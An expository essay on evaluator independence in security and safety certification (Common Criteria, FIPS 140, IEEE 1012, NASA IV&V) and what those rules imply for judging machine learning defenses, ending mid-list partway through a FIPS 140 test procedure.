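# Evaluator independence in security and safety certification, and what it offers machine learning assurance

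## Roles in an evaluation and kinds of independence

Evaluator independence means that the people who judge a product have no ties to its makers that could bias their judgment. Security and safety certification schemes have had rules about it for decades. Examples include Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of information technology products; FIPS 140, the United States standard for cryptographic modules; IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions; and DO-178C, the guidance that aviation authorities apply to aircraft software. Their rules differ a good deal, but where a failure would be serious, all four limit how much an evaluation can rely on the designer's own claims.

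Machine learning has mostly done without such limits. A *defense* is a method for keeping a system working correctly under attack, such as training an image classifier so that an attacker who alters a few pixels cannot make it misread a road sign. The researchers who invent a defense usually also choose the attacks, run them, and report the *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attacks within a stated limit. Outside attackers have since broken many defenses that looked strong in the original papers. It is unclear how much of this comes from researchers testing their own defenses and how much from the difficulty of attacking something well. If difficulty is the main cause, rules about who may test will not help much.

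The older fields allow developers to test their own products. Standards Portal's *Conformity assessment approaches*, a guide to the American system, lists the manufacturer among those who may test a product, inspect it and declare that it conforms, and excludes it only from certification and accreditation. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, wrote in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies assessing their own AI systems have better access to the relevant material and more mature methods than outsiders currently have. The agency still thought these assessments were unlikely to be enough, partly because an organization may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach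 has fared in other industries.

### Who does what

An evaluation can involve six roles. The *developer* is the organization that designed the product or, for a machine learning defense, its authors. The *sponsor* commissions and pays for the evaluation. In *Terms and Definitions*, the glossary of the security certification body TrustCB, the sponsor also gets the right to use the certificate and is typically the developer. The *evaluator* examines and tests the product. The *certifier*, often a government body, reviews the evaluator's report and issues the certificate. The *accreditor* checks whether a laboratory is competent and impartial enough to test. The *relying party* acts on the result and bears the loss if it is wrong.

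The relying party may have had no say in any of this. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes bank customers who dispute a card payment. These customers chose neither the bank's equipment nor the laboratory that evaluated it, yet the bank asks the court to accept the equipment's certification as evidence that the customer was careless or lying, and frequently does not disclose the certification report.

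The same paper describes a case in which nobody filled one of the roles. A British banking association approved PIN-entry terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". A licensed laboratory had tested the one that Murdoch and his coauthors examined, but no government certifier had taken part, so nobody with power over the laboratory's license had read its work. The association avoided the word "certified", but vendors used it anyway.

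In a typical paper on a machine learning defense, the authors are developer, sponsor and evaluator at once. Peer reviewers come closest to a certifier, though they usually judge the paper without rerunning the attacks. There is no accreditor. The relying party is whoever deploys the defense or builds further research on it.

The standard vocabulary for the evaluator's position comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a document in which the two main international standards bodies define terms for every kind of testing and certification. It has three categories:

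- *First-party* assessment is the work of whoever provides the product. The category takes in designers and owners, and also investors and advertisers.
- *Second-party* assessment is the work of someone with a user's interest in the product. Buyers belong here, and so do consumer groups and regulators who act for the public.
- *Third-party* assessment is the work of someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest either.

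In the same vocabulary, a first party's statement that a product meets its requirements is a *declaration*, and only a third party's is a *certification*. By these definitions, the robustness table in a defense paper is a declaration.

The history in Murdoch and colleagues is evidence against reading the numbering as a ranking with third-party assessment at the top. In 1970 a task force for the US Department of Defense recommended that experts test any computer holding classified information on behalf of the official responsible for running it.

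The National Security Agency later did such testing itself. In ISO/IEC's terms this is second-party work, and the agency had a strong reason to find flaws because its own side would suffer from any it missed. Under FIPS 140 and Common Criteria, commercial laboratories that the vendor selects and pays do the testing instead. These laboratories are third parties, but they have less to lose from a missed flaw than the agency did.

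### Independence, impartiality and competence

ISO/IEC added definitions of independence and impartiality to its vocabulary only in the 2020 edition. *Independence* is freedom from the control or authority of another person or organization. *Impartiality* is objectivity about the outcome, which can be understood as freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. An outsider can check independence, at least in principle, by reading contracts and organization charts. Impartiality is closer to a state of mind, which outsiders cannot observe, so schemes regulate visible ties to try to protect it.

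An evaluator can have either independence or impartiality without the other. An engineer employed by the developer may be scrupulous enough to fail the company's flagship product, while a consultant with no ties to the developer may have spent ten years arguing at conferences that this kind of design is sound. ISO/IEC's definition of independence does not mention money, so a laboratory that depends on one vendor's fees meets the definition as long as the vendor does not direct its work. Any objection to that arrangement has to rest on impartiality.

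Competence is separate from independence. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, says the value of an assessment depends on the assessor's impartiality, consistency and competence, and on whether the underlying standard is adequate. In the primer's example, a standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, however honest the laboratory is.

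Competence matters even more for machine learning defenses, because high robust accuracy can result from either a strong defense or an inept attack, such as one with a badly chosen step size. The figure alone doesn't distinguish the two. When a laboratory fails to crush a steel beam, by contrast, someone can check the gauge on the press to see how much force it applied.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

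Calling an evaluator "independent" does not specify which tie is missing. The most useful breakdown of the kinds of independence is in an annex to the 2004 edition of standard 1012 from IEEE (2005), the engineers' professional society. The standard covers verification and validation, which means checking that software matches its specification and serves its purpose.

*Technical independence* requires people who took no part in developing the software and who form their own understanding of the problem. They must also use or build their own test and analysis tools, and may share the developer's only where a separate version would cost too much, as with a compiler or a large simulator. They must first test any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software, unless it is an off-the-shelf tool with a long history of use.

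*Managerial independence* means that the organization responsible for checking the software is separate from both the one that develops it and the one that manages the program. The checkers decide which parts to examine, which techniques to use and what schedule to follow, and they send their findings to the program's managers without first asking the developers for approval.

*Financial independence* puts control of the checking budget outside the development organization, so that nobody can starve an awkward investigation of funds.

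IEEE then grades five common arrangements:

| Form | Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organization does the checking | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | One lead contractor manages the whole project, and the checkers report to it | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organization works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
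| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who attend the developers' reviews and mainly check that procedures hold | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

These grades are less firm than they look. A committee studying the Space Shuttle's software used nearly the same scheme in National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, but judged the modified form more harshly. IEEE grades that form's technical and financial independence as rigorous, but the committee found neither its technical nor its managerial independence complete, because developers and checkers take both direction and money from the same lead contractor. In the committee's example of the classical form, one US Navy laboratory wrote software for the Trident submarine program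 and another checked it. The two teams are separate in all three respects, but both belong to the Navy, so someone who drew the boundary around the whole Navy could call the arrangement first-party.

Separation also delays feedback. The Air Force told the committee that independent checking had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that findings took longer to arrive the farther the checkers were from daily development. The integrated form therefore gives up some technical independence to get faster feedback.

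IEEE has since replaced the 2004 edition, most recently in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). NASA still uses the three kinds. Its *SWE-141* requires independent checking of software for human spaceflight, for projects that cost more than $1 billion over their life, and for some smaller projects. The checkers may not belong to a company associated with the development organization, and there must be no conflict of interest, "actual or perceived". A project that meets the criteria but does not receive central funding must pay for the checking itself or get a waiver. Financial independence in this sense depends on who controls the budget, even if someone else supplies the money.

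There is some evidence that new reviewers find problems others missed. NASA reports from its own checking program that problems in the Shuttle and the International Space Station came to light well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had worked on both, and that new tools and perspectives help reveal such problems. This evidence is weak because the program is describing its own usefulness, but it supports technical independence in particular.

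All three kinds concern ties between evaluator and developer. A fourth, *error independence*, means that one examiner's misses do not predict another's. Suppose two laboratories each overlook three flawed products in ten. If the second overlooks three in ten of those the first missed, their errors are independent. If it overlooks nearly all of them, its agreement with the first adds very little evidence. IEEE comes close to this idea when it remarks that internal teams can miss an error because they share the assumptions that led the developers to miss it. Separate organizations can share assumptions too. Two laboratories with different owners, managers and budgets may hire from the same graduate programs and run the same attack software. Rules about organizational structure cannot prevent this, and the only direct way to test for error independence is to give both laboratories the same flawed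 products and record which ones each misses.

### Four hard cases

**A test team in another department** performs what ISO/IEC calls first-party assessment, because the organization that provides the product also judges it. IEEE classes this arrangement as internal, and the team's independence depends on where the reporting lines meet and who controls its funding. The Shuttle committee described the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which reported to the center's director and not to the Shuttle program. The office was therefore managerially independent, but it was not financially independent, because part of its funding for this work came from the program. The committee also worried that peer pressure could affect what internal teams report and when. An AI company's internal red team, the staff who attack its models before release, is in much the same position.

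Whether an outside laboratory that runs the developer's test suite counts as a third party depends on who controls its work. ISO/IEC classes an outside body as first-party if it acts on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control, and gives the example of a consultant who carries out a company's internal audits. A laboratory that only runs a script it was given is arguably first-party too. By IEEE's criteria, it has little independence beyond separate staff, because it chose neither the techniques nor the targets and brought no tools of its own.

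The exercise can still establish that the developer's numbers are real, which guards against fraud and honest mistakes, but it can't establish that the attacks were any good. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to be able to set their own metrics and criteria for similar reasons. Where a laboratory has to use the developer's attack code, IEEE's rule on shared tools suggests, as a minimum, first running the code against a model known to be weak. If the code can't break that model, its failure against the new defense is not evidence that the defense works.

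**A laboratory that wrote the product's documents.** On ISO/IEC's wording, the laboratory is independent because the developer does not control it. But a security evaluation examines design documents as well as the product, so the laboratory would be judging its own writing. This is a problem for impartiality. It is also a problem for technical independence if writing the documents counts as taking part in development, which it probably should, at least when the evaluator must judge those documents. Assigning different employees to the two jobs repairs some of the technical problem, but the laboratory's managers would still have to tell a paying client that their own firm's work was defective.

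Suppose an academic attacks a defense built by a colleague in the same field at a different university. The attacker picks the method, writes the code, doesn't report to anyone on the defense's side and is funded by a separate grant. That satisfies all three of IEEE's conditions without a contract or an accreditor. Impartiality is less clear. The attacker may be gentle because the colleague could referee their next paper. But a successful break is worth a publication and a failed one usually isn't, which gives the attacker a reason to be ruthless and perhaps to stretch the rules of the attack. That second bias does less harm than it might, because anyone can rerun a published attack and check whether it works within the stated limit. Error independence is the weak point, because people who learned the subject from the same papers tend to try the same things first.

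If the attacker and the defender work in the same university department, a literal reader of ISO/IEC could call the attack first-party, since one organization employs them both. That seems wrong, because a university rarely has a stake in one professor's defense, but the classification depends heavily on how one defines "the organization".

### What a pass is worth

An evaluator's independence affects how much a passed test should change a reader's belief. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 10% of proposed defenses are robust and that a robust defense passes any reasonable test 95% of the time. Suppose also that a weak defense passes its authors' test 80% of the time and an outsider's test 30% of the time.

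Take a thousand defenses, of which 100 are robust and 900 weak. On the authors' tests, 95 robust ones pass and so do 720 weak ones. Of the 815 that pass, about 12% are robust, so the reader who started at 10% has learned almost nothing. On the outsiders' tests the same 95 robust defenses pass, along with only 270 weak ones, and 95 out of 365 is about 26%. In general, with a prior probability *p*, a pass rate *r* for robust defenses and *w* for weak ones, belief after a pass is

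*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

The formula doesn't include who ran the test, so independence matters only through the pass rates, chiefly by lowering *w*, the rate at which weak defenses pass. If an outsider with no ties and no skill passes 90% of weak defenses, a pass leaves the reader with a 10.5% probability that the defense is robust, lower than after a pass on the developer's own test. A laboratory that reruns the developer's suite has the same 80% rate as the developer, except where it catches cheating or mistakes. Even after a pass from the good outsider, the defense is more likely weak than robust. To raise the probability from 10% to 50% with a single pass, a test would have to stop about nine in ten weak defenses.

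Authors seldom publish a defense that failed their own test. A reader whose starting estimate of 10% comes from how published defenses have fared has therefore already accounted for the defense passing its authors' test, and should not count that pass again.

A second outsider can help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether the two outsiders' errors are independent. At the same invented rates, if their errors are independent, a weak defense gets past both only 9% of the time, and two passes raise belief from 10% to about 53%. If the second outsider misses exactly what the first one missed, belief stays at 26%, regardless of who pays them or whom they report to.

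## Common Criteria: separating the laboratory from the designer and the certifier

Under Common Criteria, a developer's claim must pass two outsiders, the laboratory and the certifier, before it earns a certificate. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because the certifier works mostly from the laboratory's reports and will tend to miss whatever the laboratory left out. The certifier's main contribution is supervision, backed by its power over the laboratory's license.

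Each participating country runs its own version of the scheme, with its own certifier and laboratories, and recognizes the other countries' certificates. Canada's version is a convenient example because its rules are short and most date from May 2025.

### From contract to certificate

Suppose a company has developed a firewall and wants it certified. It also sponsors the evaluation, so it chooses a licensed laboratory, signs a contract and pays the fees. This gives the laboratory a reason to keep the company happy.

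The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria Program Instructions* (2025) divide the work that follows into four gates, each building on the one before. The first concerns the *security target*, a document that lists the threats the product should withstand and the functions meant to counter them. The developer, or a consultant it hires, usually writes the target. This is probably the easiest stage at which to skew the result, because the laboratory tests only what the target covers. A developer with doubts about its firewall's remote administration page could leave the page out of the target.

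Two rules limit how narrowly a vendor can define the security target. The Centre, which runs the Canadian scheme and acts as its certifier, gives priority to products evaluated against a *protection profile*, a standard set of security requirements for a class of products that the vendor can't trim. Where no suitable profile exists, the target must include the product's core functionality, which the Centre defines by how the vendor markets the product, and anything else the Centre considers essential to the product's security. A vendor that advertises a firewall therefore can't get it certified for its login screen alone. The laboratory has to justify any apparent gap. In a paper on a machine learning defense, the statement of what the attacker may do serves the same purpose as a security target, but the authors write it and nobody outside has to approve it before testing starts.

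At the second gate, the laboratory examines the design documents and, if the protection profile requires it, the source of randomness for the product's cryptographic keys. The developer supplies the documents, so it can mislead the laboratory by leaving things out. The conflict-of-interest clauses discussed below exist largely for cases where the evaluators' colleagues helped write those documents.

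At the third gate, the laboratory tests whether the functions work and whether an attacker can get around them. How hard it must attack depends on the assurance level the sponsor requested. The Centre expects the laboratory to test on its own premises and allows remote testing only in exceptional circumstances, such as when shipping costs are prohibitive or the vendor owns special equipment that it can't lend. The laboratory must then explain how its evaluator will control the test environment and how the Centre will observe the tests. Without that control, a developer hosting the test could adjust the setup between attempts.

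The laboratory also searches public sources and runs automated tools to find known vulnerabilities. The Centre won't certify a product with an unmitigated vulnerability that matters for security. The vendor must apply a patch if it has one. Otherwise, it may remove the affected function or switch it off. If the function is only switched off, a customer who turns it back on is no longer running the product that the laboratory evaluated and the Centre certified.

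All this should take no more than six months from the day the Centre lists the product as under evaluation, which happens once the security target has passed. The limit is sensible because product versions are short-lived, and a certificate for a version nobody sells any more isn't much use. But it puts pressure on an evaluator who notices something odd in the fifth month. The laboratory can ask for an extension but must explain why it needs one, and the Centre may end an evaluation that has been delayed too long.

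The fourth gate is the final evaluation, in which the laboratory gathers its findings in an *evaluation technical report* and sends it to the certifier. A laboratory could distort the result by recording a verdict for work it barely did. *NVLAP Common Criteria Testing* (Leaman, 2014), the American accreditation rules also known as NIST Handbook 150-20, addresses this risk by requiring laboratories to keep enough evidence for an independent body to determine what the evaluators did on each item and to agree with the verdict. Laboratories must keep these records for at least five years.

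Under the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Quality manual v4.2* (2023), the certifier reads the laboratory's evidence (including the technical report), independently repeats part of the evaluation work, and watches some of the tests in person. Repeating the work is the most valuable of these checks for catching the laboratory's own mistakes because it doesn't rely on the laboratory's account, but the manual sets no minimum for how much the certifier must repeat. Either side can raise problems in written *observation reports*, and the laboratory must answer those from the certifier. If a problem matters beyond one product, the Centre sends all its laboratories an anonymized version with the solution, which then applies to every later evaluation.

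Certifiers could also bias the result. In Canada they are government employees, and the Centre doesn't charge for certification. Nobody with a vested interest in whether a certification succeeds may work on it, and certifiers must declare anything that might amount to a conflict of interest. This is strong financial independence by the standards of these schemes, but the declarations cover only the interests of individuals. The Centre belongs to the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency, which protects government systems and also collects foreign intelligence. The agency has a good reason to want flaws found, because the government buys certified products. But its intelligence work could give it a reason to leave some flaws in place, and a certifier's personal declaration wouldn't reveal that.

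If the product passes, the Centre posts the certificate and a certification report on the international Common Criteria website. Buyers can then check what the evaluation covered, which makes it harder to present a narrow security target as a broad one.

The firewall will change after certification, and the developer's claims will then count for more than they did during the evaluation. For an update, the developer writes an analysis of what the changes affect, and the certifier uses it to decide whether they are minor enough for the certified status to carry over without a full evaluation. A developer who understates a change could avoid new laboratory testing unless the certifier notices.

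### How a laboratory gets its license

A laboratory must first be judged fit to evaluate. The common requirement is ISO/IEC 17025, a general international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. An accreditor checks that the laboratory meets the standard, and the certifier then adds its own conditions.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Canadian Common Criteria program requirements and procedures for testing laboratories* (2025) assigns laboratory accreditation to the Standards Council of Canada. The Centre also takes part in the accreditation review and supplies technical assessors for it. This is practical, since few people outside the scheme know how to judge an evaluation, but it means that the accreditor's opinion is not really separate from the certifier's.

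Leaman describes the American process in more detail. The accreditor reads the laboratory's quality manual, visits the premises, then waits for the laboratory to complete a first evaluation under the certifier's supervision. The accreditor renews the accreditation annually and makes a full visit in the first renewal year and every two years after that, typically sending two assessors for two days. The laboratory must also complete at least one supervised commercial evaluation every two years, and it can be suspended immediately if it loses key staff.

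The first evaluation is supposed to prove competence, and Canada and Sweden require something similar. In all three countries, the laboratory is tested on a real product whose sponsor wants a certificate. The certifier can judge whether the evaluators followed the method, kept proper records and worked well together. But because nobody knows beforehand what flaws the product contains, the certifier can't tell what share of them the evaluators missed, so it can't tell how often the laboratory would pass a weak product. Using a product with flaws planted in advance would give a better estimate of that rate.

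The countries differ on what happens to a candidate laboratory if the product in its trial evaluation fails. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Licensing of Evaluation Facilities* (2021) allows a laboratory to get its license even if the product never gets a certificate, so a candidate loses nothing by being strict. In Canada, a candidate whose trial stalls because the product can't meet the requirements may have to carry out another one, depending on how much the Centre could observe. That gives the candidate a reason to pick an easy product and to hope that it passes. The Centre must approve the choice of product and examines a trial more closely than an ordinary evaluation, which probably keeps the problem small.

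### Who may advise and who may evaluate

Canada sets out its conflict-of-interest requirements for laboratories in four short clauses. A laboratory must have procedures to stop its management from unduly influencing the outcome of an evaluation. If a parent company controls the laboratory, the laboratory must show enough separation to prevent the parent from exerting such influence or improperly obtaining the vendor's confidential information. It must also have procedures to prevent conflicts of interest between staff who help a sponsor prepare a product and staff who evaluate it. It must tell the Centre about any change of ownership or management within ten working days.

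The American and Swedish rules are more specific about individuals:

| Scheme | Design work | Advice to the vendor | Parent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 | Not mentioned in the conflict clauses | Procedures must prevent conflicts between advisers and evaluators of the same product | Must be unable to influence results or improperly see vendors' information |
| United States, 2014 | Nobody may develop and evaluate the same product | Nobody may advise on a product and then evaluate it | Evaluators must be separate from other staff of the parent |
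| Sweden, 2021 | Two-year gap before evaluating, as a recommendation | Two-year gap after advice on obstacles to certification, as a recommendation | Covered by a general duty to identify conflicts |

The American prohibition also covers documents, so staff who wrote or advised on a security target or a protection profile may not evaluate it. The prohibition doesn't expire, but it applies to "the same" product, and a vendor and its laboratory could reasonably disagree about whether this year's version of a firewall is the same product as last year's. Sweden's gap runs from the evaluator's involvement with the supplier, so disagreements over versions matter less, but it lapses after two years and isn't strictly binding. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security says laboratories "shall" have procedures to identify conflicts, which permits no deviation, but that they "should" keep recent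 designers and consultants off the evaluation, which is a preferred course they may depart from if they can justify doing so.

All three sets of rules mostly separate employees, not companies. One company may sell a vendor both advice on how to pass and the evaluation itself, as long as different employees do the two jobs. Canada's third clause only makes sense if its drafters expected this. The American rules require a laboratory to keep its evaluators physically and electronically apart from its consultants, so their drafters also expected laboratories to have consultants.

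The American rules are stricter during a new laboratory's initial evaluations, when neither the laboratory nor any other division of its parent corporation may consult on the products under evaluation. Leaman says this is to ensure "the independence of the evaluation". But that reason seems to apply just as much after the laboratory is accredited, when the certifier watches it less closely. Perhaps the rule covers only initial evaluations because the certifier wants to see what the laboratory can do without help from colleagues who already know the product. If so, the rule has more to do with competence than with conflicts of interest.

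There is a case for letting laboratories advise vendors. Few people understand the criteria well, and most of them work at laboratories, so a rule that moved advice to separate firms might make it worse. Early advice can also spare everyone an evaluation by showing a vendor that its design can't pass. The Canadian scheme relies on such help. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security regards advance preparation, such as an analysis of where a product falls short, as a necessary part of a modern evaluation, and its six-month limit makes it risky for a vendor to start without that preparation.

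Still, the separation can be weak in practice. Canada requires a laboratory to employ at least two qualified evaluators, and Sweden will license a laboratory with only one. At a firm of that size, the adviser and the evaluator may well share an office, and their managers still want the client to come back. Canada's clause on undue influence by management is meant to counter that pressure by requiring the laboratory to have procedures, but the managers those procedures restrain are presumably also in charge of them.

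The clause about parent companies matters because a laboratory's parent may compete with the developer whose product is being evaluated. The Common Criteria Portal's *Licensed Laboratories* includes facilities that carry the names of Thales, Leonardo, Deutsche Telekom and Keysight, all large corporations with businesses well beyond evaluation. Thales, for instance, sells security products. A rival that brings a product to such a laboratory has to hand over its design documents, and has reason to worry about leaks and harsh treatment. The laboratory's independence from the developer doesn't remove these risks, because they come from its tie to the developer's competitor.

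### What the European scheme adds

The European Union has replaced its members' national Common Criteria schemes with a shared one, the European Common Criteria-based scheme (EUCC). Implementing Regulation 2024/482 established the EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. National schemes had another year to finish evaluations already under way.

The regulation recognizes two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high". In the text that Glama reproduces, "substantial" corresponds to the lower two of the five Common Criteria levels of vulnerability analysis, and "high" to the upper three. A laboratory needs accreditation for either. For "high" it also needs an authorization from its country's cybersecurity certification authority, which must be satisfied that the laboratory has the expertise to carry out attacks of that difficulty. Accreditation to a general standard is weak evidence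 that the staff can break into a smart card, and the authorization addresses that weakness.

The European scheme also requires certifiers that issue "high" certificates to undergo a peer assessment at least every five years, in which certifiers from other member states examine how they work. Canada instead relies mainly on periodic reviews by the certifier's own management and on assessment under the international arrangement. The obvious weakness of peer assessment is that assessors may go easy on others because they will be assessed in turn, possibly by the same people.

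At the "substantial" level, the European arrangement is looser than Canada's in one respect. An accredited private company can act as certifier and charge a fee, so the client may be paying both the laboratory and the certifier that judge its product.

European law is stricter about advice. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under which the scheme operates, bars the bodies that assess products, and their staff, from any activity that may conflict with their independence of judgment, particularly consultancy. A laboratory that followed this literally could not assign a consultant and an evaluator to the same client's product, even if it kept the two strictly separate. It is harder to say whether the prohibition covers sister companies under the same parent, and a corporation determined to sell both services would presumably try to use one.

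### The PIN entry devices

The terminals that British banks approved as "Common Criteria evaluated" had gone through only the laboratory stage of this process. They show that a laboratory's license alone provided little assurance, at least at the time.

The protection profile for these terminals required a terminal either to detect an added PIN-tapping device with high probability or to respond automatically so that the PIN stayed safe. Murdoch and colleagues describe how to defeat the Ingenico i3300, one of several terminals advertised as having passed evaluation. An attacker could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a line that carried card details and PINs unencrypted, and hide the tapping equipment in a compartment in the back of the terminal. The attacker could then use the captured data to copy the card's magnetic stripe and use the copy at cash machines that didn't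 yet read chips. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the Cambridge researchers published theirs.

The researchers could not find out which laboratory had done the evaluation. They also asked for the report and were refused. In a proper Common Criteria evaluation, both the laboratory's name and the report would have been public.

GCHQ, the British intelligence agency whose information security arm ran the UK scheme, saw a draft of the Cambridge work and objected that the researchers were blaming the wrong process. It said that anyone may use the published criteria to evaluate a product, but the result has no automatic standing with anyone who didn't commission it. It argued that certification ensures the laboratory followed the method, the security target was valid and the attacks were appropriate. GCHQ concluded that questions about these terminals should go to the manufacturers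 and the banking association.

This is correct as a point about evidence. Nobody attempted certification, so the case can't show that certification fails to catch a paperclip attack. But it also doesn't show that certification would have caught the attack, and GCHQ's argument depends on that assumption. With the report withheld, an outsider can't tell what went wrong in the laboratory. The evaluators may have missed the attack, worked to a security target that left it out, or found it and been ignored. A certifier would have been well placed to prevent the second and third of these failures, and might have helped with the first by repeating some of the tests.

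The reply is much weaker as an answer to cardholders. Hardly anyone except the people who run certification schemes knows the difference between "evaluated" and "certified", and the vendors blurred it by advertising certification. The phrase was credible because the name and the laboratory's license both came from the official scheme. GCHQ was in a better position than any bank customer to protect the name from such use, but Murdoch and colleagues complain that it seemed uninterested in doing so.

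Later rules elsewhere close part of this gap. Sweden requires laboratories to have procedures that prevent them from using their licensed status to promote work outside the scheme, or from giving misleading information about it. In Canada, a laboratory can lose its approval for misusing the scheme's logos. Both rules bind laboratories, but in the British case the banking association and the vendors did the advertising. Swedish laboratories must also keep the certifier informed of all their evaluations in progress under the scheme. That duty does not cover private evaluations, so a licensed laboratory could still test a payment terminal for a private client without the certifier knowing.

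## FIPS 140: keeping design help apart from testing

Under Common Criteria, one company can advise a vendor and evaluate its product as long as different employees do the two jobs. FIPS 140 bars everyone at a laboratory from testing a product if the laboratory's staff designed any part of it. It also leaves testers less room for judgment than Common Criteria does, and it allows vendors to perform one kind of test on their own products.

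The products are *cryptographic modules*, the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption, digital signatures and similar functions inside a boundary the vendor defines. A module may be a tamper-resistant card in a server or a code library that other programs call. The current standard, FIPS 140-3, sets requirements in eleven areas, such as user authentication and physical security, at four levels of strictness. Vendors care about it because US federal agencies must use validated modules. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), data protected by unvalidated cryptography counts as unprotected.

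### From module to certificate

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced their joint validation program in 1995. The program is the certifier, and the evaluator is an accredited laboratory that the vendor chooses and pays. The accreditor is another part of NIST, but it is not fully separate from the certifier, since the program's staff set the exam for prospective laboratories and take part in the site visits.

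The laboratory reads the module's documents and source code and tests the module. If it finds a violation, it tells the vendor and may work with the vendor to fix it before sending anything to the government. Laboratories face penalties for submitting modules that don't conform, so nearly every report the government receives should be a pass. This saves the reviewers time, but it hides how often modules fail at first and what it took for them to pass.

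The program's reviewers then read the report and send technical questions to the laboratory. When they are satisfied, the program issues a certificate that covers only that version of the module. It also adds the module to a public list, along with a *security policy* that describes for buyers what the module does.

The program has too few reviewers for its workload. Lawlor (2025), speaking for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that it had about 15 people for 236 modules in process, and counted seven validations in August and September 2025. Lightship has an interest in faster reviews, but Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in NIST's draft *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that review has struggled to keep pace. The dates in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for one Amazon server component show that the module waited 329 days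 for a review that took 25, and that the laboratory and the program then spent another 23 days settling comments.

To shorten the queue, the program planned narrower reviews for some modules, such as software at the lowest security level. Those modules' certificates depend more heavily on the laboratory's work. The shortage has affected accreditation too. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced that the accreditor had stopped taking applications from new laboratories, including any received since the start of 2025, because the program lacked the resources to assess them.

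### What a laboratory may not have done

The accreditation handbook by Moore, Trapnell and colleagues (2022), *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing*, forbids a laboratory to test a module if its staff have:

- designed any part of it;
- developed original documentation for any part of it;
- built, coded or implemented any part of it; or
- had any ownership or vested interest in it.

The 2025 manual has the same four items in nearly the same words, but it applies them to what "the laboratory" has done. The difference could matter when an engineer designs a module for a vendor and then joins a laboratory. Read literally, the handbook disqualifies the whole laboratory from testing that module, but the manual does not, because the laboratory itself did not design it. Neither document sets a time limit on disqualification.

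The rules are looser about the rest of the company. A third-party laboratory may have no financial interest in the work beyond its fees, which are themselves a source of bias, and it must keep its testers physically and electronically separate from the company's consultants and product developers. Like the American Common Criteria rules, this separation rule assumes that the company has consultants, so the company could apparently help design a module in one division and test it in another, provided that the designers don't count as laboratory staff.

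A laboratory may also explain the standard to a vendor at any stage and write some of the documents the standard requires, though both come close to design work. It may write the documents only if the module already exists and the content comes from the vendor's own material. These documents include the security policy, the user guidance and the *finite state model*, which describes every condition the module can be in and what moves it between them. The laboratory must tell the program which documents it wrote and keep a mapping from each one to the vendor's originals.

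The line between permitted and prohibited help is clearest when a vendor has finished its code but never made a finite state model. NIST counts source code as vendor documentation, so the laboratory may derive the model from the code and still test the module. If the laboratory had written the same model before the code existed, as a specification for the programmers, it could not test the module.

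This keeps the laboratory from judging its own design, but it can also make the evaluation less able to catch programming mistakes. When a vendor writes the model before the code, comparing the two can reveal where the programmers departed from the plan. If the laboratory derives the model from the code, the model will reproduce any mistakes in the code, so the comparison can't reveal them.

Advice is harder to police, partly because nobody outside the conversation hears it. A vendor might describe how it plans to store keys and ask whether the plan would pass. The laboratory can answer that it wouldn't and point to the requirement. If the vendor then asks what would pass, the laboratory is still clarifying the standard if it lists the accepted methods, but it is doing design work if it sketches how to build one of them into the module. The most useful answers probably fall somewhere between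 the two.

Cryptographic keys have to be unpredictable, so a module needs an *entropy source*, such as a noisy circuit, to supply raw randomness. The laboratory's expert is responsible for writing the analysis that justifies the source's compliance, and the laboratory submits it. In effect, the laboratory argues the vendor's case while also acting as evaluator, and the government's reviewers may be the first readers of the analysis who had no part in producing it.

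A laboratory may have to judge its own work after certification. If an outsider believes that a validated module breaks a requirement, the program forwards the complaint to the laboratory that tested the module. The laboratory may consult the vendor before recommending whether the complaint has merit. The program reviews the recommendation and makes the decision. Asking the laboratory is sensible because it knows the module best, but it also has the most to lose from admitting a mistake, since it can lose its accreditation over substantial errors in its reports. Sending such complaints to a second laboratory as well would cost more, but it would give the program an opinion from a laboratory with less to lose.

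### Working through one requirement

FIPS 140 requirements take the form of *assertions*, statements that must be true of the module. For each assertion, a companion standard lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the tests the laboratory must perform, so testers don't decide for themselves what to look for. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's changes to that list.

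Assertion 09.28, for example, requires a module to provide a way to erase all its unprotected keys and other sensitive values. An owner might need this before discarding the module, or if they learn that someone is about to steal it. The vendor must document how the erasure works, when it is possible, which values it removes, and which it leaves in place and why. The vendor must also explain why the erasure is too quick for an attacker to exploit.

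The laboratory then has four main tests:

1. Check that the documentation contains all of this and that the reasoning is accurate. The burden of proof is on the vendor, and if anything is unclear the tester must ask for more.
2. Find out which values are in the module, give the erase command, and then try to use each unprotected value in a cryptographic operation. No value may still be accessible.
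3. Run the erasure and check that it finishes before an attacker could take advantage.
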